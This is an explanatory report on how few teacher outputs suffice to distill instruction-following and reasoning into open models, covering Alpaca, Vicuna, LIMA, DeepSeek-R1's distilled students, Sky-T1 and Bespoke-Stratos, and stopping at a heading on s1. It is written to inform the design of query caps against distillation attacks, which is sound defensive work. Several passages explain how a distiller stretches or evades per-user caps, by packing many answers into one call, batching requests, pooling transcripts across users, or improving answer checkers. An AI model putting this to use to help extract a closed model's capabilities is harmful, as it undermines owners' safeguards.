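# How few teacher outputs were enough to distill narrow skills and reasoning into open models

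## What distillation from outputs is and how its size is counted

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. In the form this report covers, the student's developer sees only the teacher's text answers to questions and uses them as training data. Much distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Distillation is disputed when the teacher is a closed model, which outsiders can question but whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the owner keeps private. Anyone who can question such a model can collect its answers and train an open model on them.

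Owners object partly because copying takes a fraction of the time and money that the original work took. They also worry that the copy will lack safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) notes that a developer can copy a capability through distillation without building safeguards to match. One response is a query cap, a limit on the calls or output tokens that one user may draw from the teacher. Anthropic already uses a similar measure. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defenses, the journalist 许 (2026) writes that accounts which keep trying to extract the reasoning of Claude, Anthropic's model, face tighter usage limits. A cap would also need monitoring, which US security agencies recommend. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against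 U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises companies to watch for usage out of proportion to a subscription, and for new accounts that go straight to the maximum.

The problem is more acute at a secure facility where outside researchers study a closed model. The facility protects the weights, but the model's answers can leave in the researchers' notes. If a few hundred answers were enough to copy a skill, guarding the weights would protect less than it seems to. This worry is plausible, since Anthropic lists security research programs among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. But researchers need to ask a lot of questions and a cap would limit their work, so it matters a good deal whether the right cap is a hundred answers or a million.

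### Training on a teacher's text

A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights over an enormous body of text so that it gives high probability to the tokens that follow. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

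Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining (the loss is the number that training tries to make small), except that it counts only the tokens of the answer and ignores those of the prompt. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $y_{<t}$ for the answer's tokens before position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Suppose the prompt is the question about France and the teacher's answer has two tokens, "Paris" and a full stop. If the student at first gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.80, and after some training 0.90 and 0.95, the loss falls as follows (with natural logarithms):

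- before: −log 0.50 − log 0.80 = 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.92
- after: −log 0.90 − log 0.95 = 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16

Some models write step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. A trace can be thousands of tokens long, so one example can add thousands of terms to the sum.

Nothing in the formula mentions the teacher's probabilities, which is why text is enough. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, show why the procedure still deserves the name distillation. The ideal would be to make the student's probabilities over whole answers match the teacher's. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

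$$\sum_{y} p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\,\big[\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the sum runs over every answer the teacher could give. The first term in the brackets does not depend on the student, so training can ignore it. The second involves far too many possible answers to add up, so developers replace the sum with one answer that the teacher actually wrote. What remains is the fine-tuning loss above. So each call to the teacher buys one draw from its distribution of answers, and a second call with the same prompt buys another draw, which may or may not be worth having.

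People with more access to the teacher can use richer methods. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, found that grading one or two well-chosen tokens per answer, about 0.05% of the total, in most cases matched or beat grading all of them on mathematical reasoning. This requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student chose, which a user who receives only text does not have. Owners of closed models can also restrict the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the model's internal reasoning as protected because it can reveal information that the final answer withholds and help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

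### Calls, prompts, kept examples and tokens

"They distilled it from 1,000 examples" can mean several things, because a developer can count the calls made to the teacher, the distinct prompts used, or the examples kept after filtering out wrong, repetitive or overlong answers. The developer can also count the output tokens the teacher generated, including those in discarded answers.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) defines a query budget $Q$, the total number of calls a user can make, and a data budget $D$, the number of distinct prompts the user has. When $Q$ is larger than $D$, the user can repeat prompts, for instance to retry those that got wrong answers. When $Q$ is smaller, the user has to choose which prompts to send. Filtering and training happen on the user's own machines and count against neither budget.

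*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of teacher calls can differ from the number of training examples. To train its students, the team took 30,000 mathematics questions from a public dataset that supplies three answers to each, all from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Whoever built the dataset therefore made at least 90,000 calls. Each training method assembled 30,000 examples from those answers, so counting only the training examples would understate the calls by a factor of three. The team also dropped any trace longer than 8,192 tokens. The kept traces can hold at most about 246 million tokens (30,000 × 8,192), and the teacher must have written considerably more than they contain.

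The gap between calls and examples can be wider, because some calls are used to write questions or grade answers and produce no training examples. Agents are models that carry out a task through many steps. A single agent trajectory (the full record of one attempt) usually takes many calls and may end up as one kept example.

The relative sizes of datasets also change when they are counted in tokens. By Lambert's rough figures, the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset from 2023, come to about 10 million tokens, while the more than one million examples in OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, come to about 10 billion. OpenThoughts 3 therefore has around twenty times as many examples but a thousand times as much text. Its examples average nearly 10,000 tokens, compared with about 190 for Alpaca, so a thousand reasoning traces of that length would hold roughly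 as much text as the whole of Alpaca. A cap on tokens would distinguish a one-word answer from a 10,000-token proof, which a cap on calls counts equally, but it falls harder on legitimate users whose questions need long answers.

Papers on distillation mostly report the number of examples kept for training, while the companies and agencies trying to stop it use other units. Anthropic measured the campaigns it found by number of exchanges, and NSA, CISA and FBI use both requests and tokens. By October 2026 Anthropic was measuring its progress in reasoning tokens extracted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). There is no fixed conversion between these units. Turning a result about kept examples into a cap on requests or tokens requires knowing how many answers the developer discarded and how long the answers were, which papers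 do not always report.

### The tests that recur

Whether a student has picked up a skill is a matter of its score on some test. Five tests come up again and again:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour high-school contest of 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and its two papers a year give AI developers 30 questions.
- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, an older and mostly easier collection of competition mathematics.
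- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, pitched at doctoral level.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 1,319 in the part set aside for testing.
- LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from contest websites and keeps adding new ones, so that developers can test a model on problems that appeared after its training data.

AIME, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) designed for people, is a coarse test for comparing models because each of its 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), an entry in a public library of AI tests, reports a score of 76.7% for one small model, with a standard error of 7.9 points, and 40.0% for another, with a standard error of 9.1. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of questions, and some of it cancels out when two student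 models are compared on the same questions.

Developers can also average scores over many runs of a test, which reduces the effect of luck in single attempts but doesn't make up for a small number of questions. Lambert reports that during the development of Olmo 3, an open model, AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of 0.54 points across runs that each averaged 32 attempts. The standard deviation was 0.25 points on MATH and 1.48 on GPQA. A two-point difference on GPQA between a student trained on 1,000 examples and one trained on 2,000 could therefore easily be noise, while a jump from 20% to 60% on AIME could not.

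### What a success or a failure with N examples proves

For a given teacher, student, test and success score, $N^*$ is the smallest number of kept examples with which some recipe reaches that score. The recipe includes the choice of prompts, the way of sampling and filtering answers, and the training settings. If one run succeeds with $N$ examples, then $N^*$ is at most $N$. If a run with $N$ examples fails, we can conclude very little about $N^*$, because another recipe might have worked with the same number.

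Yan and colleagues, for example, trained a student with 4 billion weights on 448,000 examples, and it reached 88.5% on AIME 2024. They present 448,000 as economical, about a tenth of what most comparable open projects used, and it may well be. The result shows that 448,000 examples were enough for that student, but not that 100,000 better-chosen ones would have been too few.

The same team's smaller experiments show how much results depend on how the training examples are produced and selected, even when their number is fixed. They drew 50,000 mathematics answers from the teacher at a low sampling temperature, which favors the most likely wording, and another 50,000 at a higher temperature, which produces more variety. The student trained on the varied answers scored 1.4 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025. Doubling the varied set to 100,000 added nothing on AIME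 2024 and 2.8 points on AIME 2025. These differences are small, around one question each, so none is strong evidence by itself. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained three students on two sets of 10,000 traces, one with abandoned lines of reasoning in every trace and one with none. The clean set generally gave better accuracy, so testing only the other set would have made 10,000 examples seem less useful.

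Training on a small dataset can also fail because of poor settings or an unlucky random seed. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) with a new base model, then repeating the best few settings with different seeds, because the seed alone can change the final model meaningfully. A team that trains on a small dataset only once, with settings tuned for a large one, learns little about small datasets. Luck can also make a run succeed, but this matters less. If the best of five training runs really is better, someone copying the teacher can also train five times and keep the best model, without making more calls to the teacher. The success is false only if the luck was in the scoring, and retesting the same model will reveal that.

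The evidence can therefore show that a cap on teacher calls is too loose, but not that it is tight enough. If a developer distills a skill with $N$ kept examples and few extra calls, a cap of $N$ calls is too loose to protect that skill against that kind of student. A cap of half $N$ might also be too loose. The number of examples needed may differ for another student, since one that learned more of the subject in pretraining may need fewer. A student can also reach a given score on AIME without matching the teacher at mathematics.

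Lower limits are much harder to establish. A sample-size curve, which plots the student's score against the number of kept examples with everything else unchanged, is more informative than a single failure because it shows where one recipe stops working. If several teams using different recipes all saw scores collapse below the same number of examples, a lower limit near that number would be plausible, at least until somebody found a better recipe. Showing that a limit holds for every recipe would require a theoretical argument.

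## Instruction-following from 52,000, 70,000 and 1,000 examples: Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA

Between March and May 2023, three teams fine-tuned Meta's pretrained LLaMA models into chat assistants using datasets that seemed tiny at the time: 52,000 examples for Alpaca, about 70,000 for Vicuna and 1,000 for LIMA. The teachers and students were far weaker than current models, so these numbers don't estimate how much data would be needed today. The three projects, one of which (LIMA) hardly involved a teacher, also don't quite show that very little data is enough to copy a model, although people cite them as proof of it.

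### Alpaca: 52,000 examples from a few thousand calls

Alpaca's recipe is an adaptation of one that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) published in *Self-Instruct*. Instructions are slow work for people to write, and people tend to think of the same few kinds. So the team had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only been through pretraining, produce its own training data:

1. The team wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked answer. These formed the starting pool.
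2. A prompt showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
3. A second prompt sorted each new instruction into classification tasks (those with a short list of possible answers) and all others.
4. A third prompt had GPT-3 write an input and an answer for the instruction. For classification tasks GPT-3 wrote the answer first and then an input to fit it, because otherwise most inputs came out with the same answer.
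5. A program threw out malformed results and any instruction too similar to one already in the pool. The rest joined the pool, and the cycle began again.

The similarity test in the last step uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in both instructions in the same order, possibly with gaps. If the instructions have $m$ and $n$ words and that series has $L$, the similarity is $2L/(m+n)$. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" have seven words each and share six, so their similarity is 12/14, or 0.86. The cut-off was 0.7, so the program would have dropped the second one.

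This gave 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples (some instructions had several inputs) for about $600. One author checked a sample of 200 and judged only 54% valid in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model that had learned from human-written answers. GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so it can't have picked up an ability from a stronger model. This looks like elicitation, meaning training that brings out an ability the student already had. But the student did 10% better in human ratings when Wang and colleagues kept the prompts and had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers.

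Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford turned this into plain distillation in *Alpaca*. The teacher was text-davinci-003, a closed model that already followed instructions well, and the student was the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. Generating the data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

The Stanford team also made each call produce far more. Self-Instruct needed separate calls to answer each instruction, whereas Alpaca's prompt asked for a whole list of finished tasks, each with its instruction, input and answer. In the code that tatsu-lab, the team's software repository, made public, every prompt shows the teacher three of the 175 seed tasks and leaves it to continue from number 4. The program cuts the teacher off when it reaches number 20. The repository's description speaks of ["generating 20 instructions at once"]

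, as tatsu-lab puts it, but the three examples and the cut-off leave at most 16 new tasks per completion.

At 16 examples per completion, 52,000 examples need at least 3,250 completions. The true number was higher because the program discarded tasks that were too short, too long, cut off, too similar to others, or about things the model could not handle, such as images. The budget gives a rough upper figure. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) count 4.4 million tokens in Alpaca's data, or about 85 per example, which is less than half of Lambert's rough estimate for the total. Sixteen such examples plus the prompt come to perhaps 2,000 tokens. If text-davinci-003 cost the same two cents per 1,000 tokens as GPT-3, $500 bought about 12,500 completions of that size. Each completion therefore probably yielded between 4 and 16 kept examples.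 The code also sent prompts in batches of five, so a provider that counted each batch as one request could have recorded as few as 650 requests.

A cap of 52,000 calls would therefore have been much too high to stop Alpaca, and even a cap of 10,000 might not have stopped it. Packing several answers into one call works only when they are short. Alpaca's averaged 65 tokens, while a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens needs its own call.

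Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, on everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The judges had also built one of the two models. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity, and found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with its teacher. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though Dodoma replaced it in 1974. The result is decent evidence that a small model can learn to answer short everyday requests about as acceptably as its teacher, but weak evidence about anything harder.

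### Vicuna: conversations that users had already held

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a stronger chatbot that students and faculty from several universities released two weeks after Alpaca. They downloaded about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, then removed inappropriate and low-quality ones and split long ones to fit the model's context window. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Training cost about $140 for the smaller model and $300 for the larger.

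Vicuna's developers made no calls to ChatGPT for this data, because the people who posted the conversations had already made them. Each conversation took several calls on average, whereas a single call produced several of Alpaca's examples. For a later version, Zheng and colleagues, who include much of the Vicuna team, cut 125,000 conversations into 257,000 pieces averaging 2.9 exchanges, or about six replies per conversation. If the original 70,000 conversations were similar, they contained around 400,000 replies.

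Limiting each user would not have prevented this, since each person who posted on ShareGPT may have asked ChatGPT very little. The same problem would arise at a secure facility if researchers pooled their transcripts. Each researcher's cap would have to be low enough that the total across all of them was still safe.

### GPT-4 as judge

LMSYS considered the tasks used to test Alpaca too easy to separate good chatbots, so it had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write 80 harder questions in eight categories, including role-play, coding and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4 then compared the answers of two chatbots and scored each out of ten. It rated the larger Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The project's headline claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality comes from this result.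 LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

That ratio does not measure how much of ChatGPT's ability Vicuna had. Without any fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B scored 513, or 74% of ChatGPT's total, in its own comparison with Vicuna. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent, rising to 704 when GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a 13-billion-weight Alpaca.

The order of the answers mattered even more. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reran the comparison on the same 80 questions and swapped the two answers. GPT-4's verdict between Vicuna and ChatGPT changed on 37 of the 80. Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in either position, and only four verdicts changed. GPT-4's judgement that Vicuna beat Alpaca therefore held up when the answers were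 swapped, but its judgement that Vicuna came close to ChatGPT depended heavily on their order.

Zheng and colleagues later tested the method more carefully and found further weaknesses. They padded 23 answers by adding a rephrased copy of a list each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. But GPT-4 graded mathematics badly, accepting a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference answer cut this to 3 of 20. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some newer model families still favor longer answers, while Claude leans slightly toward shorter ones.

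Despite these problems, GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for human taste. In a test with 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, it agreed with the people on 85% of the first-round comparisons that did not end in a tie, while the people agreed with one another on 81%. But human taste is a poor guide to whether a student model has copied an ability, and the results by subject show why. In comparisons against a range of chatbots, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of the time on humanities questions, not far behind GPT-3.5's 53.8%. In mathematics, Vicuna-13B won 18.0% of the time and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

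### LIMA: 1,000 examples, with answers mostly by people

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a much larger LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 examples. They chose widely varied prompts but kept the answers similar in style, all in the tone of a helpful assistant.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
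| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The authors themselves | 200 | 334 |

The team took only top answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and required a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. It excluded answers written in the first person. It picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular Reddit comments are often jokes. The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but more than half of the answer text.

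Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. The most informative comparison was with a version of Alpaca that the team built by training the same 65-billion-weight LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. People preferred LIMA's answers more often, even though that model had 52 times as many examples.

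Part of that preference may be for fuller answers, since LIMA's training answers were about ten times as long as Alpaca's. The test prompts also somewhat favored LIMA. A second group of its authors wrote 230 of the 300, and the team acknowledged that the two groups had been in contact beforehand. Still, Alpaca's 52,000 short and often careless answers clearly had no great advantage over LIMA's 1,000 good ones.

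Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. The claim about knowledge is hard to dispute here, since 1,000 examples could not have contained the facts needed to answer 300 unrelated prompts.

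An experiment with conversations also fits the hypothesis. The original 1,000 examples contained no dialogues, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. The team added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model. Failures fell to 1 in 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples can show a model that a conversation is wanted, though they are too few to teach it to understand one. LIMA was less reliable on safety. With 13 examples of full or partial refusals in its training set, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

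The part of the hypothesis about capabilities has weaker support. Most of the tests measured whether people liked an answer or whether it met the request, and none measured how well LIMA solved hard mathematics or programming problems. A student could do well on these tests and still lack abilities that GPT-4 had.

People wrote nearly all of LIMA's answers, so LIMA measures how little data it takes to shape a model's style of answering, not how many teacher outputs it takes to transfer an ability. It also implies that a query cap can't protect that style, because a competitor can reproduce it without querying the teacher.

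Zhou and colleagues named the labor of choosing and writing examples as the main limitation of their approach. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), a team that included five of LIMA's authors, automated much of that work in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples, had it write instructions that existing web documents could answer, and then had it pick the best pairs. On a public leaderboard, the LLaMA model produced after two rounds beat every other LLaMA-based model trained without distilled data.

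### How far the datasets could shrink

Alpaca probably had far more examples than it needed. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on subsets of the Self-Instruct data, human ratings of its answers almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. On the standard language tasks, improvement leveled off at a few hundred. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same 7-billion-weight student on 10,000 of the 52,000 examples. That model won 44% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. The full Alpaca had won about half, but on different prompts and with different judges, so the difference is weak evidence of what the other 42,000 examples added.

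LIMA tested the effect of quantity more directly, using a LLaMA with 7 billion weights and filtered Stack Exchange answers. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of each student's answers from 1 to 6, and the grades did not improve as the training set was repeatedly doubled, up to 16 times its original size. The kind of data did matter. With 2,000 examples each, students trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher than those trained on unfiltered ones, and Stack Exchange's varied questions produced better scores than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. The grading limits what this test can show, since GPT-3.5 was one of the models that reliably preferred padded lists, and a six-point scale for helpfulness might miss a gain in accuracy.

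LIMA's title, *Less Is More for Alignment*, also goes further than this experiment, which found that more examples of the same kind brought no gain. That is a good reason to stop collecting them, but it isn't evidence that having fewer helps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, nonetheless presents LIMA as improving generalization by using a smaller set of examples.

Later work on selecting training data took up the idea. *MOSAIC* (2026) cites LIMA alongside *AlpaGasus: Training a better alpaca with fewer data* (2024), which applies the idea to Alpaca's own examples. LIMO, a 2025 project on mathematical reasoning, took its name from LIMA and made a much bolder claim.

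Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a distilled LIMA. They took conversations containing at least three exchanges with GPT-4 from the ShareGPT data, sorted them into 3,000 clusters and kept the most central one in each. They trained one 7-billion-weight LLaMA on these 3,000 conversations and another on the full set of 257,000 pieces. GPT-4 scored the two students almost equally on open-ended questions, at 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, while LLaMA without fine-tuning got 2.74. The small set held about 12,000 teacher replies and 4.8 million tokens. Alpaca's 52,000 examples contained roughly as much text, but the student trained on them scored 4.54. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because every conversation in the small set came from GPT-4 and the student went through them five times instead of three.

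On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the student trained on 3,000 conversations scored 37.3%, barely above the original LLaMA's 35.2%, while the student trained on the full set scored 47.1%. The scores don't show whether the larger dataset taught the student new facts or helped it use facts it had learned in pretraining. The 3,000 conversations were enough for the student to rate well with the judge of chat answers, but far too few to match the full set on MMLU. Later imitation experiments similarly found that students copied a teacher's style more readily than its ability.

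## Reasoning from 800,000, 17,000 and 1,000 traces: DeepSeek-R1, Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO

Competition mathematics tests a student model's ability more directly than judges' preferences do, because an answer is right or wrong regardless of style. In January and February 2025, five teams fine-tuned open models on reasoning traces and reported large gains in competition mathematics. Their datasets ranged from 817 to 804,745 examples.

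These projects followed o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI hid o1's traces, so nobody outside the company could train on them. Within months, three other models produced long traces that anyone could read. Two were open models from Chinese companies, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek's R1. The third was Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. As the student, all five teams trained some version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, which makes their results easier to compare than most.

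### DeepSeek-R1: 800,000 examples from the developer's own teacher

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the rewards for mathematics and programming came from simple checks, such as whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its tests. Partway through training, DeepSeek built a dataset to fine-tune R1 itself, and later reused it for distillation.

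To build it, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from the partly trained model and kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek used its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the answer with a reference. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and some of these were reused from V3's fine-tuning data.

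The dataset had 395,285 examples on mathematics, 211,129 on programming, 10,395 on logic, 10,124 on science and engineering, and 177,812 on everything else. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on this data. It averaged their AIME scores over 64 attempts per question.

| Student | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
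|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that did not write long traces, scored 9.3% on AIME and 49.9% on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored much higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but much lower in science, which shows that a student can overtake a much larger model on one narrow skill while remaining behind it on others.

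DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-weight student could have done as well without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science problems. Each step used 512 of the model's own attempts, for a total of over 5 million, about six times the number of examples in the distillation set. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on MATH-500, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model did better on all four, by 25.6 points on AIME but only 2.7 on MATH-500.

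Each of the teacher's answers therefore taught this student far more than one of its own attempts. A developer shut out by a query cap can still use reinforcement learning to get much of the way to the same performance on AIME, and nearly all of the way on MATH-500, without calling the teacher, though this takes more computing.

The 800,000 examples are an upper limit on how many the students needed, and probably a very loose one. DeepSeek did not report training any student on a smaller part of the data. It had little reason to use fewer examples, since it owned the teacher and puts the cost of creating its fine-tuning data at about $10,000 of the $294,000 spent on training R1. Just over half of the examples were not about mathematics, and someone who only wanted a high AIME score might not have needed them.

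### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos: 17,000 examples from two teachers

NovaSky's *Sky-T1* describes a much smaller effort by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, was no larger than the student. The team gave QwQ questions from public datasets and used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, to rewrite its traces in a uniform format. To discard wrong answers, the team compared mathematical results with the reference solutions and ran programs against the tests supplied with each problem. By NovaSky's count, this produced 17,000 examples, with roughly 10,000 on mathematics, 5,000 on programming, and about 1,000 on science and puzzles from an earlier project.

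The rewriting greatly increased the number of answers kept. For one collection of programming problems, the checker treated the last block of code as the finished program, and only about 25% of QwQ's answers passed. After GPT-4o-mini tidied them, more than 90% did. Without the rewriting, the team would have needed several times as many calls to QwQ to keep the same number of examples. Each rewritten trace required a call to GPT-4o-mini, but that model only had to copy out reasoning that QwQ had already done.

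Training took 19 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $450, a widely quoted figure that excludes the cost of generating the data. The student's score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 (from 5 correct answers to 13), from 76.2% to 82.4% on MATH-500, and from 45.5% to 56.8% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 40.0% on AIME in the same comparison, which is why NovaSky advertised a home-made o1-preview for under $450. But o1-preview was far ahead on GPQA Diamond, at 75.2%.

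For mathematics alone, the student probably needed fewer than 17,000 examples. In an earlier run, the team used 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems and got the same 43.3% on AIME. Adding programming examples lowered the score to 36.7%, a difference of two questions that could be noise, and adding harder problems of both kinds brought it back to 43.3%. The extra 13,000 or so examples added programming ability but no visible gain on AIME.

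NovaSky first tried smaller students, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and saw only modest improvements. For instance, training a 14-billion-weight programming model on one of the code collections raised its LiveCodeBench score from 42.6% to 46.3%. The team also found that the small models' outputs were often repetitive.

*Bespoke-Stratos*, from the data company Bespoke Labs, suggests that 17,000 traces can be enough for a small student. Bespoke Labs reused NovaSky's recipe in the same month, with R1 as the teacher. The final set had 16,700 rows, according to *reasoning datasets*, a public list of such collections. R1's traces were tidy enough to use without rewriting. Generating them took an hour and a half and cost $800, according to the dataset's page, *stratos r1*.

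Trained on this data, a 7-billion-weight student improved from 10.0% to 20.0% on AIME 2024 and from 74.2% to 82.0% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is only three questions, too few to prove much, but the MATH-500 gain is 39. The student's programming score rose from 31.9% to 36.1%, hardly more than the gain NovaSky had called modest. R1's traces therefore helped a small student at mathematics, but these results differ less from NovaSky's than they first appear to.

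The 32-billion-weight student gained much more from the change of teacher. It scored 63.3% on AIME, against Sky-T1's 43.3%, and 93.0% on MATH-500, against 82.4%. The two datasets drew on the same sources and had the same proportions of each subject. The filtering and the exact problems also differed, so the change of teacher may not explain the whole gain, but it is the most obvious difference.

Bespoke Labs also tested DeepSeek's distilled models. At 32 billion weights, DeepSeek's model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 66.7% on AIME, one question more than Bespoke's model, trained on about 17,000. At 7 billion weights, DeepSeek's model scored 43.3% and Bespoke's scored 20.0%, a gap of seven questions. Small students may need more examples, but the gap could also reflect their starting points, since DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student had started as a specialized mathematics model and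 Bespoke's had not.

NovaSky's program for checking mathematical answers often failed to find the answer in a correct solution and rejected it. Bespoke Labs used GPT-4o-mini as the checker instead, and the share of solutions it could keep rose from 25% to 73%. At those rates, collecting 10,000 usable mathematics examples would take about 14,000 calls to the teacher instead of 40,000. A developer with a cap on calls can therefore get many more usable examples by improving the checker, and the teacher's owner has no way to prevent this.

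### s1: 1,000 examples chosen from 59,000

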